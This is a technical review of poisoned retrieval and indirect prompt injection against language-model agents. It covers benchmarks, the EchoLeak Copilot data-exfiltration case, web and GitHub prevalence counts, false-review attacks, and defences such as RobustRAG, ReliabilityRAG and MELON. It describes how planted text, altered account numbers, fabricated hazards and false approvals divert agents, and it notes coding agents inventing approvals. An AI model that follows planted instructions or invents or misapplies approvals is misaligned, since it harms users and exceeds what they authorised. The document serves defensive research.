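# Detecting and Responding to Poisoned Retrieval in Language-Model Agents

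## How retrieved text can change what a model does

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as an email account, a file system or a payment service. It depends on retrieved context, which includes documents, web pages, messages, the results of earlier tool calls and notes stored in a previous session. People other than the user write much of this text. Poisoned retrieval is retrieved context that someone has planted or altered to change what the model says or does. When the planted text contains instructions addressed to the model, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker puts the instructions in a source the agent consults instead of typing them into the user's chat.

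Defenders have to notice the poisoned text, or its effect, before the agent does something harmful, and decide what happens to the agent's work after an alert. Both tasks are easier to think about with an understanding of how retrieved text changes what a model does.

### The agent loop

In one *AgentDojo* test task (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved as a file.

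1. Request. The user's instruction enters the model's input, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. Retrieval. The model doesn't yet know the amount or the payee, so it writes a tool call: a structured request to run the file-reading tool on that file.
3. Context. The software around the model runs the call and appends the bill's text to the model's input.
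4. Proposed tool call. With the request and the bill both in its input, the model writes a second call, to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number as arguments.
5. Execution. The software runs the payment, appends the result to the input, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in symbols. The user's request is q, and the history up to step t is H(t). An action a(t) consists of a tool name and its arguments. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on the request and the history, a(t) ~ π(· | q, H(t)). The executor E runs the action and returns an observation, o(t) = E(a(t)). Appending (a(t), o(t)) to H(t) gives the new history.

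The notation makes two facts easy to see. Proposing an action and executing it are separate events, so a check can stand between them, and a payment that the model has only proposed has cost nobody anything. The other fact favours the attacker. An observation that enters the history stays there, and every later action depends on it. Wang and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful if the attacker's action runs at any step after the contaminated observation, however late. (An agent that saves notes between sessions can carry the influence further still.)

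### One stream of text

The model receives the history in that formula as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, rather than as a record with labelled fields. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the bill are joined end to end. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models follow instructions in content, whoever wrote it, because they cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its origin. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. The two attacks have a similar cause, but the same defence doesn't work well for both. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that a program can check structured input against a fixed format, while ordinary prose has no such format.

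Developers can mark where retrieved text begins and ends, for instance by wrapping all tool output in special delimiters, a technique known as spotlighting. But the delimiters are tokens too, and only training makes a model treat the text inside them differently. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how spotlighting changed the share of attacks that succeeded. The share fell from 37.8% to 27.6% with GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 11.9% to 14.9% with Llama 3.3 70B. All three models were old by 2026, and Li and colleagues chose them partly because newer ones have probably been trained on the stock attack that the test uses. Still, the differences between the models are what one would expect if training teaches them to follow delimiters to varying degrees, so defenders can't rely on delimiters as a firm boundary.

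### Instructions and falsehoods

An attacker can poison the bill in two ways. They can add a line telling the assistant to send money somewhere else, or they can change only the account number.

The added line is an instruction, and it has to divert the model from what the user wanted. This leaves a sentence in the file that no bill would normally contain, and perhaps a tool call that the task did not need. The changed account number leaves no such traces, because the model reads the bill, calls the payment tool as the user intended, and copies the number. A detector that looks for instructions would miss this change, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would still pay the wrong person.

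Retrieved text can contain an instruction without being an attack. Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. An agent that ignores it can't finish the purchase. Coding projects also contain notes for their own agents in places that human readers don't see. Defenders care about whether the text has moved the agent away from what the user wants and has authorised, and checking for instructions is a poor substitute for determining that.

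There is little evidence on which of the two kinds succeeds more often. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs, all running on the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by planting adversarial passages inside otherwise relevant documents, and recorded a security break in 47% of runs on average. It varied the passages from outright directives to implicit suggestions, but the 47% pools them, so the two can't be compared. The paper also puts "prompt-centric" attacks below 20%, yet its table of exposed designs marks direct prompt injection as breaking all eight in at least 30% of runs. It is hard to see how both figures can be right, so the lower one is weak evidence that planted documents succeed more often than planted commands.

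### Three outcomes

Poisoned text can cause harm by leading a model to misuse a tool, by misleading a person who trusts the model's answer, or by making it appear that someone approved an action.

An unsafe tool action is the most visible of these. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Puppala and colleagues separate two faults that might look the same in a log. In one, the agent calls a tool it had no authority to call. In the other, it calls a permitted tool with arguments that are not permitted, such as a file path outside the permitted folder or a payment above the limit. The bill with the altered account number is an example of the second fault, so a list of permitted tools would not stop it.

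In an unsafe recommendation, the model tells someone that a product is safe, a candidate is the strongest or a source is authoritative, and the person acts on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web pages, found 1,040 planted texts that promote content or products, 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that push a job candidate. A gate on tool calls can't help here, since the recommendation involves no tool call and the harmful step is the reader believing it.

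A false approval is a statement that a person or a check authorised an action when no authorisation covers it. An agent that would otherwise pause before making a large payment may go ahead if its input contains the words "finance has signed off". Puppala and colleagues tested a related class of attack, authorisation confusion, and measured a break rate of 54%, higher than for poisoned documents.

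False approvals come about in three ways, and a defender who investigates one will find different evidence each time.

An attacker can plant an approval in a document, and the model repeats it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a setting where this would take little effort. Software projects on GitHub increasingly coordinate their own agents through hidden markers in public discussion threads, and 47 of these markers, in 10 projects, record approvals or bypassed checks. The markers were genuine, but they are plain text, so anyone who can comment can imitate them. An investigator can at least trace a planted approval to a passage and ask who wrote it.

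The model can also invent an approval that appears nowhere in its input, as coding agents have done in real sessions. In that case, a search of the retrieved text won't find the approval, which is evidence that the model made it up.

A model may also apply a real approval to an action the user didn't approve. For example, the user approves the December bill, and the agent pays January's as well, or pays December's to a different account. The record will show a genuine approval from the right person, so only comparing the exact action approved with the exact action proposed exposes the problem.

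### The Copilot flaw of 2025

The best-documented case of the whole chain, from planted text to disclosed data, is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract an organisation's internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval step could add the email to the model's input alongside internal documents. The email's instructions then shaped the answer so that internal data left the organisation. According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported the flaw, now known as EchoLeak, in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and both published on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the severity at 9.3 out of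 10 and lists the flaw as fully mitigated and never exploited. The final score in the US national vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection "weaponized" in a production system, which is too strong for a demonstration with no known victims. The demonstration does show that the mechanism worked in a widely used product, even though Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected prompts.

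### How common poisoned text is

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from demonstrations of this sort. Large counts now exist for the open web and GitHub.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. The largest group, 8,469 instances, was meant to make the model reading the page produce garbage, and thousands more were requests that AI companies' crawlers not reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the page's structure was preserved.

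Google also scanned archived web pages and reached a similar conclusion. It found a number of pranks, some attempts to manipulate search assistants, and few sophisticated attacks, but it found 32% more in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025.

GitHub is a better place to look for serious attackers, because agents there often hold access tokens and can run commands. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments for text that an agent would see but a human visitor would not. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text directed at AI, or 16 per million items. Two thirds of these were instructions from projects to their own agents, and 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Of the attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 9 named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's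 configuration first. Nineteen of the attacks sought secrets. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any once the hidden comments were removed.

Other channels are less well measured. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found injections in about 1% of résumés, which would make hiring by far the most contaminated setting with a reported rate. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Attackers are therefore using email, the channel that EchoLeak used, but at an unknown rate.

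These figures count texts in existence, but an agent doesn't read texts at random, so they don't give the probability that a given task goes wrong. An agent that processes strangers' bug reports for a prominent AI company faces a far higher attack rate than one in 3.3 million, since 19 of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to a handful of large AI and cloud vendors. An agent that reads only a company's own files might encounter almost no attacks unless an attacker gets write access to those files.

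### Two benchmarks and what they measure

To compare defences, researchers need attacks in quantity, and two benchmarks supply most of the numbers in the field.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks. Each setting has a handful of attacker goals, and pairing every user task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 attacked cases. By June 2026 that count had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text is placed in locations such as an email body or a file. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment for the attack's effects, such as a money transfer or a sent email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection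 that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn in 2026 because they thought AgentDojo had become too easy to satisfy. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it reads along the way. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attacked cases. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They all require replanning and include at least one helpful third-party instruction on the path to completion.

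Three metrics are standard. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack, as Debenedetti and colleagues define it, is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effect. Li and colleagues use the same name for a measure that ignores side effects, so an agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's counts as a success. The two benchmarks' figures for utility under attack are therefore not comparable.

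Detectors are also measured by their recall, the share of poisoned cases they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless cases they flag.

Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show that a low attack success rate is not meaningful by itself. The three products in the table are classifiers that scan tool results for injections.

| GPT-4o on AgentDyn with | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack (looser measure) | Attack success rate |
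|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI blocked nearly every attack, but it also blocked nearly everything else because it could not distinguish a login prompt from an injection. PromptGuard2 did not interfere with ordinary work, but it missed many attacks. When it detected one, it discarded the entire tool result, including the part needed for the user's task, so task completion fell to 20.8%.

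Both benchmarks use planted instructions, so their scores don't measure how agents respond to documents that merely state something false. AgentDyn's default attack is also fixed and generic, and Li and colleagues themselves consider it weak against the latest models. A low score on it therefore doesn't show that an agent would resist an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Why most alarms are false

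There is a further problem that no benchmark shows, because benchmarks attack far more often than the world does.

Take 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 poisoned tasks. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. Of 2,093 alarms, 95 are real: about 4.5%. In general, if p is the share of tasks that are poisoned, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

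p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only five real alarms. For even half of the alarms to be real, f would have to drop below 0.1%.

The assumed rate of one poisoned task in a thousand is also generous. At 1%, the figure for résumés, about a third of alarms would be real. At GitHub's rate of one in 3.3 million, with one item per task, about one alarm in 70,000 would be real. If the 2% false-alarm rate applies to each tool result rather than each task, a harmless task with seven tool results has about a 13% chance of setting off the detector at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

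Something very similar happened to Nakibly and Babo. Their second-stage classifier, a capable model with a detailed prompt, labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks. Reviewers confirmed 32 of them, or 3%. An earlier keyword search had produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false positives, many from people discussing prompt injection. Google had the same problem on the web, where research papers and security blogs routinely quote injections.

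If each alarm halts the task and calls a person, and each review takes five minutes, the 2,093 alarms require about 174 hours of work to find 95 poisoned tasks. Reviewers who see 21 false alarms for every real one will also start approving tasks without checking them, and the detector will then protect nobody. As a rule of thumb, halting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the average harm prevented is more than about 21 times the harm a needless halt causes. That is easily true for an irreversible transfer of a large sum, but almost certainly not for a summary of the morning's email.

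For most tasks, a lightweight second check is the better first response. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones then reach a person, so nearly half of the alarms that person reviews are real. However, 14 or 15 poisoned tasks now get through, up from 5.

That arithmetic assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second language model reading the same passage with a similar prompt may well be misled by the same wording, so the second check should look at different evidence. In Nakibly and Babo's study, for example, a plain text comparison with each project's own form templates removed 7,890 of the 13,141 items that the classifiers had kept, because the hidden text came from the template, not from the person who posted the item. The comparison was based on where the text came from rather than how suspicious it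 sounded, and it didn't need a model.

The loop also lets an agent keep reading and drafting while the second check runs, instead of halting, as long as the software holds back any call that pays, sends, deletes or publishes. A false alarm then causes a short delay, and if the alarm is real, no harm has been done yet.

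## False documents that contain no instruction

The bill with the altered account number misleads an agent without giving it any instruction. Attackers can do the same on a larger scale with reviews, forum posts and product pages, since anyone can write them and agents treat them as evidence. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false safety warning can steer an agent.

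### A false safety warning

Each agent in the study read a page of reviews and listings and recommended one provider. The pages covered ten travel services, from scuba centres to taxi drivers, with 50 travellers' questions for each. The researchers planted reviews that accused the legitimate providers of a hazard, such as a lapsed certification, and praised a fictitious competitor. These made up a quarter of the reviews on the page, and none addressed the model. The attack succeeded if the agent named the fictitious provider as its main or only choice.

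To test whether the hazard itself mattered, the researchers put other texts in the same position and quantity. They also ran the planted texts and some genuine reviews through two injection detectors.

| Text on the page | Agent picks the fictitious provider (no detector) | Passes ProtectAI | Passes Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hazard | 60.4% | 100% | 78% |
| Injected instruction | 66.0% | 54% | 16% |
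| Complaint of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive review, no complaint | 6.8% | – | – |
| Nothing planted | 0.7% | – | – |
| Genuine reviews | – | 100% | 92% |

The false hazard worked nearly as often as an outright command, while an accusation of misconduct worked no more often than ordinary praise. On all four models in that comparison, the hazard's success rate was 23 to 84 percentage points higher than the accusation's.

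Specific, relevant detail can be enough for a false review to succeed. Zendel and colleagues tested reviews that compared the providers on concrete qualities and mentioned no danger, and these succeeded more often than the hazard on four of the six models. This complicates their conclusion that the safety framing drives the effect. The hazard does seem to work differently, since agents that fell for it usually removed the legitimate providers from the list instead of ranking them lower. It was also the most effective text against the most resistant model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 22.5% success compared with 9.3% for the comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the most susceptible to the hazard, at 86.5%. The researchers ran most of the models between March and May 2026, and none is a flagship of late 2026.

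The paper describes a single fabricated hazard as sufficient, but the smallest number of planted reviews it reports is four. On a page of 120 reviews, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with four planted reviews and 78% with 32. An attacker evidently doesn't need to dominate the page, though this test covered only one service and two models, one of them near its ceiling throughout.

The attack also carried over to finished products. In 20 trials each, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the fictitious provider every time, Perplexity's Comet browser 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20%. Injected instructions managed 20%, none and none. (Brave's assistant fell for both attacks in every trial.)

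When the agent had to search for its pages, the attack's success depended heavily on the search method. The attack succeeded 30–57% of the time with a keyword search over two of the services, and 1–31% of the time with a search by similarity of meaning. Fetching five pages instead of three made the keyword search more likely to return a poisoned page, but overall success fell from 57% to 50%, presumably because the extra clean pages diluted the poisoned page's effect.

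A false document can mislead a model with an invented product as well as an invented danger. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real products with fake ones on saved web pages and asked 12 models for recommendations. One altered page led models to recommend the fake up to 27% of the time, and altering all of the top three pages raised this to 73.8%. Models were easier to fool about products they knew little about. Reasoning before answering didn't help, and often led models to make up evidence that the fake was popular.

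### Why injection detectors let it through

Like the altered bill, a false review contains no instructions for an injection detector to find. ProtectAI's classifier, which wrongly flagged login prompts as attacks in AgentDyn, flagged none of the false hazards here. Retraining it on false reviews wouldn't let it tell whether a sentence like "This operator's licence has lapsed" is true, because it sees only the sentence, which reads the same either way.

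Zendel and colleagues estimate each attack's success behind a detector by multiplying its success rate by the rate at which it gets past the detector. Their estimates for the false hazard are 60.4% behind ProtectAI and 47.1% behind Lakera Guard, which are 1.7 and 4.4 times the figures for injected instructions. The 47.1% is probably too low because Lakera Guard screens each review separately. Blocking 22% of the planted reviews would leave 78% on the page, and four reviews were enough in the smaller test.

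Review websites had this problem years before agents did. In data from Yelp, reviewers' behavior was a much better way to identify suspect reviews than the text they wrote. An agent that sees only page text can't check account histories, but it can compare what different documents say.

### Answering from each passage separately

The main defence built on such comparison comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the results to a model. Ordinarily the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can colour its reading of the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which keeps them apart:

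1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing.
3. It discards every keyword whose count falls below a threshold, μ = min(0.2·n, 3) for short answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
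4. The model answers again from the surviving keywords, without the passages.

Multiple-choice questions can be decided by a majority vote without keywords, and this vote gives the simplest version of the guarantee. An attacker who replaces k′ of the k retrieved passages controls at most k′ votes, so the attacker cannot change the winner if the leading answer among the remaining honest passages is ahead by more than k′ votes. For free-form answers, the certification procedure works out every set of keywords that could survive and checks the answer each set produces.

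On 100 short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, Mistral-7B with RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack. With one false passage among the ten, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 16% when the model was given all the passages together. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions, whatever a single malicious passage said. The guaranteed figure is much lower than the test result because it covers every possible malicious passage, and the test used only one kind. With five malicious passages in ten, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

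Answering from each passage separately works poorly for questions that need two documents, such as an invoice for the price and a contract for the discount. RobustRAG can instead answer from groups of passages, but this leaves fewer votes, and one bad passage spoils its whole group.

### Ten passages

Suppose an agent searches for the account a supplier uses, and the search returns ten documents. Nine give an account ending in 41 and one is irrelevant. An attacker then replaces some of the nine with documents giving an account ending in 97. The number of answers stays at nine, so the threshold is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and an account number needs to appear in at least two answers.

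With one planted document, 41 has eight votes and 97 has one. RobustRAG drops 97, and the agent pays the right account.

With three planted documents, 41 gets six votes and 97 gets three. A majority vote still picks 41, but both numbers clear RobustRAG's threshold. The final prompt lists the surviving keywords alphabetically without their counts, so the model has to choose between 41 and 97 with no indication that 41 had twice the support. Two planted documents would have been enough to put both numbers in the prompt. A majority vote fails only with five planted documents, when 97 leads five to four.

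Now suppose there is no attack and the supplier has changed banks. One document is the genuine notice of the new account, 97, and eight are older invoices that list 41. RobustRAG drops the only correct document, and the agent pays a closed account. The count is eight to one, as in the first case, so no threshold can get both cases right.

Real document collections produce this situation without an attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses a test collection with two outdated documents and one current document per question, so a vote would favour the outdated answer. In a preliminary experiment, outdated text misled GPT-4o on 16 of 66 items and a Claude model on 27 of 77. A rule that prefers the more recent document reduced both counts to zero, but only when the current documents had correct dates, and the paper doesn't treat those zeros as a realistic estimate.

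The vote also weakens when few documents are relevant. If two documents give 41, one gives the planted number, 97, and seven are irrelevant, then n is 3 and the threshold is 0.6, so 97 passes with a single vote. This situation is common. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, only 19–31% of the documents Google returned for three sets of test questions contained the correct answer word for word.

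Zendel and colleagues tested a rule for agents based on the same principle as the vote. They told the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were suspiciously alike. The agent could mention such a claim but needed independent support before rejecting a provider over it. Across three models and three services, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98% of their answers, so they had read the claim but did not act on it.

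That is a large effect for one added instruction, but the attackers in the test didn't know about the rule and didn't try to fabricate support. The rule also has the same drawback as in the supplier example. When a customer is the first to report a real hazard, no other customer's report backs it up, so the rule could lead an agent to recommend a dangerous provider. Nobody has measured how often this would happen.

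### Contradictions and search rank

ReliabilityRAG keeps the separate answers but replaces the keyword count. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradiction. The software then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the selected documents in full, so it loses less detail than it would with a list of keywords.

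With three planted documents in the supplier example, the six documents that give 41 form the largest consistent set, and 97 never reaches the model. But when the supplier really has changed banks, the eight old invoices form the largest set, and the genuine notice doesn't reach the model even if it ranks first, because rank only breaks ties.

If the contradiction checker never errs and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the selection is exactly the honest set. Honest documents don't contradict one another, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the documents. Any consistent set that includes a malicious document must exclude every honest one, so it contains fewer than half.

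Shen and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as k grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the checker's error rates stay below set limits. The theorem gives no figure for ten documents, so they simulated that case and found that the method worked with up to about three malicious documents. Both results assume that the checker's errors are independent. Planted documents that repeat the same claim could easily break this assumption, since a checker that misses one contradiction will tend to miss the others.

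The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on 100 RealtimeQA questions. The attack replaces one document in ten with plain false text.

| Method | No attack | False text ranked first | False text ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents read together | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The benefit varies with the questions. On Natural Questions, a set drawn from real searches, false text in the first position cut the undefended model's accuracy only from 66.6% to 58.6%, and ReliabilityRAG scored 64.2%. The method is practical at this size, raising the median query time with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

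When four out of ten documents carried injected instructions, ReliabilityRAG kept about 52% accuracy with Mistral-7B, twice RobustRAG's 26%. But for that test the researchers had replaced every document that lacked the answer with a paraphrase of one that had it, so the six clean documents all gave the same answer. Such agreement is rare in ordinary search results.

For longer lists, the method draws small samples of documents, favouring highly ranked ones, and compares the answers from each sample. If planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two has a 0.9² = 0.81 probability of containing none of them. With 20 such samples, the probability that at least half are clean is about 98% or more. Favouring high ranks makes the method more vulnerable to planted documents near the top of the list. In one test with 50 documents and injected instructions, the attack succeeded about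 22% of the time when the planted document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

### When agreement is the warning sign

Several of the 2026 successors still depend on most of the retrieved documents being clean. *RAGSentinel* (2026), for example, measures how each document shifts a model's internal state and removes the outliers. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which targets false text rather than injected commands, combines the documents with a proven limit on how far planted ones can shift the result's meaning.

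Other defenses treat agreement among documents as grounds for suspicion rather than trust. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes groups that look coordinated, because an attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. The paper reports that this method is weak when the search returns only a few poisoned documents, and that it may discard legitimate documents that happen to agree closely. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for an answer that recurs across documents. It leaves unsolved the case of a single poisoned document, which is the case voting handles best.

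In the supplier example, eight matching invoices could be independent records or one forger's work. Neither approach establishes who wrote them, so neither shows whether their agreement makes the invoices more or less credible.

Another option is to look for more evidence. In *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers from each document separately. The software then runs a new search for each candidate answer, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. In the supplier example, a search for account 97 might turn up a confirmation from the bank. But if the notice is the only document that mentions the new account, excluding it leaves the correct answer with no support. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second search may also return poisoned documents, since it covers the same collection.

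### Removing one passage

A defender can instead ask which passage the answer depended on. The simplest method, called leave-one-out, takes the answer the model gave, removes one passage and measures how much less likely that answer becomes. For answer O, question I, passages T and a single passage Tᵢ, the score is

sᵢ = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without Tᵢ)

Unlike a vote, this method keeps the passages together, so it can credit two documents that produce an answer only in combination. It also doesn't need a majority. Suppose one planted document raises the probability that the model answers 97 from 0.02 to 0.90. That document scores 0.88, and every other document scores close to zero.

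The method has trouble with copies. If three planted documents give 97, the probability might fall only to 0.85 when one is removed, because the other two remain. Each copy then scores 0.05, although together they determined the answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness and the standard remedy, which is to use the Shapley value. The Shapley value averages a passage's effect over many combinations of the others, including those without the copies. This takes a lot of computation for long inputs, so TracLLM scores groups of passages, discards the weak groups and splits the strong ones. It found 89% of the false texts planted by PoisonedRAG, a standard attack, among Natural Questions documents. According to *AttnTrace* (2025), TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds per answer. That is tolerable for tracing a bad answer to its source, but too slow for a check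 before every payment.

### Influence is not falsity

In the supplier example, the genuine notice of a new account would score as high as the forged one. The model answers 97 with the notice and 41 without it. A good source should have this effect, since an agent searches for documents to learn things that change its answer.

A high influence score can mark either poisoned text or useful evidence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates each sentence's influence by removing random sets of sentences and measuring the resulting changes. When the researchers planted injected instructions, the injection ranked as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. On ordinary question sets, Llama-3-8B's answers improved when the researchers kept only the most influential sentences.

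Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause an answer from sources that support it. They found that checking an answer against its most influential sources helps catch a model's mistakes. This check works when the model has misread a document, but it doesn't help when the document was planted, because a forged notice giving account 97 fully supports the answer 97.

Some defences treat strong influence as suspicious. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) measures how much attention the model gives each passage as it writes, and filters out passages that receive an unusually large share. The paper reports that harmless retrieval tends to spread influence widely, while successful attacks concentrate it. That pattern is plausible when many documents answer the question, but when only one does, that document will concentrate influence even if it is harmless, and the filter risks removing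 it.

The score also depends on what the model learned in training. A true document about a famous fact may score near zero because the model would have given the same answer without it, while a false document that changes that answer scores high. On such questions, high influence is some evidence that a document is false. It is much weaker evidence on questions about a supplier's bank details or a small tour operator's safety record, where any informative document, true or false, will change the answer.

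A high score is still useful for deciding what to check. If the payment depends on one document out of ten, a clerk can call the supplier on a number already on file and ask about that document, instead of verifying all ten.

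## Replaying a decision without the suspect text

Removing a passage and seeing what changes also works on tool calls. The software saves the agent's state, changes one part of the input, runs the model again with its tools disabled, and compares the calls the model proposes. The MELON defence removes the user's request and keeps the retrieved text. AgentSentry, a later system, runs this test too, as well as one that keeps the request and removes any text that could be directing the agent.

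### Masking the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reasoned that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the retrieved text and hardly at all on what the user asked for. The action should therefore still appear when the request is gone. MELON checks this at every step:

1. The software builds a second input from all the tool results so far. It leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and adds a neutral instruction to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
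2. The model proposes an action from this second input. The software stores any tool calls in a cache without running them.
3. The software compares the agent's real proposed calls with every call in the cache, using a model that scores how close two descriptions are in meaning. For an email it compares only the recipients, and for a payment the recipient and the amount.
4. If any pair scores above 0.8, the software ends the run before the call executes.

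The cache matters because the two runs can start the attacker's task at different points. An agent with a real request may finish the user's task first, while the masked run starts the attacker's task immediately.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o on the 629 attacked cases then in AgentDojo. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 16.06% to 0.24%, and the success rate of the strongest fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. Utility under that attack also fell, from 54.05% to 32.91%, because MELON ends the whole task when it detects an attack.

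MELON also stopped 9.28% of harmless tasks, including one that used the unaltered bill from AgentDojo. The bill contains a request to pay a stated account, so the masked run and the real run both propose the same payment, and MELON treats the match as a sign of attack. Zhu and colleagues argue that all of these false alarms are genuine risks, since the user has told the agent to act on unverified outside text. Their argument is fair for another stopped task, in which the user asks the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list, but less convincing for the bill, where the user asked for exactly this payment. The alarm also wouldn't help a clerk find a forged bill, since MELON would stop both the unaltered bill and the one with the altered account number.

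MELON tests whether the retrieved text is enough on its own to produce the call. The test gives the same result when the user's request is also enough, even though the call is then legitimate.

MELON also misses attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it, and in 73% of them the agent carried out the attacker's goal in its written reply, for instance by urging the user to buy something expensive. In another 15%, the masked run repeated a lookup that the real run could skip, so the two runs' tool calls didn't match.

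### How well MELON holds up elsewhere

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof covers a larger version that replays each step under n different neutral instructions and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an average score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 instructions, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. A matching formula bounds the chance of missing an attack. Both assume that the 100 replays make independent errors, which is unlikely when every replay gives the same planted text to the same model. The guarantee would also require 100 extra model calls per step.

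Other researchers have had mixed results with the ordinary version of MELON. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttriGuard* that it cut the average attack success rate from 16.89% to 0.26% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 15.48% to 10.46% with Llama 3.3 70B. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.27% for the same Llama model. *AgentVisor* (2026) tested MELON with a newer model, GLM-4.7. At most 1.13% of attacks succeeded, and utility under attack was between 40% and 74%.

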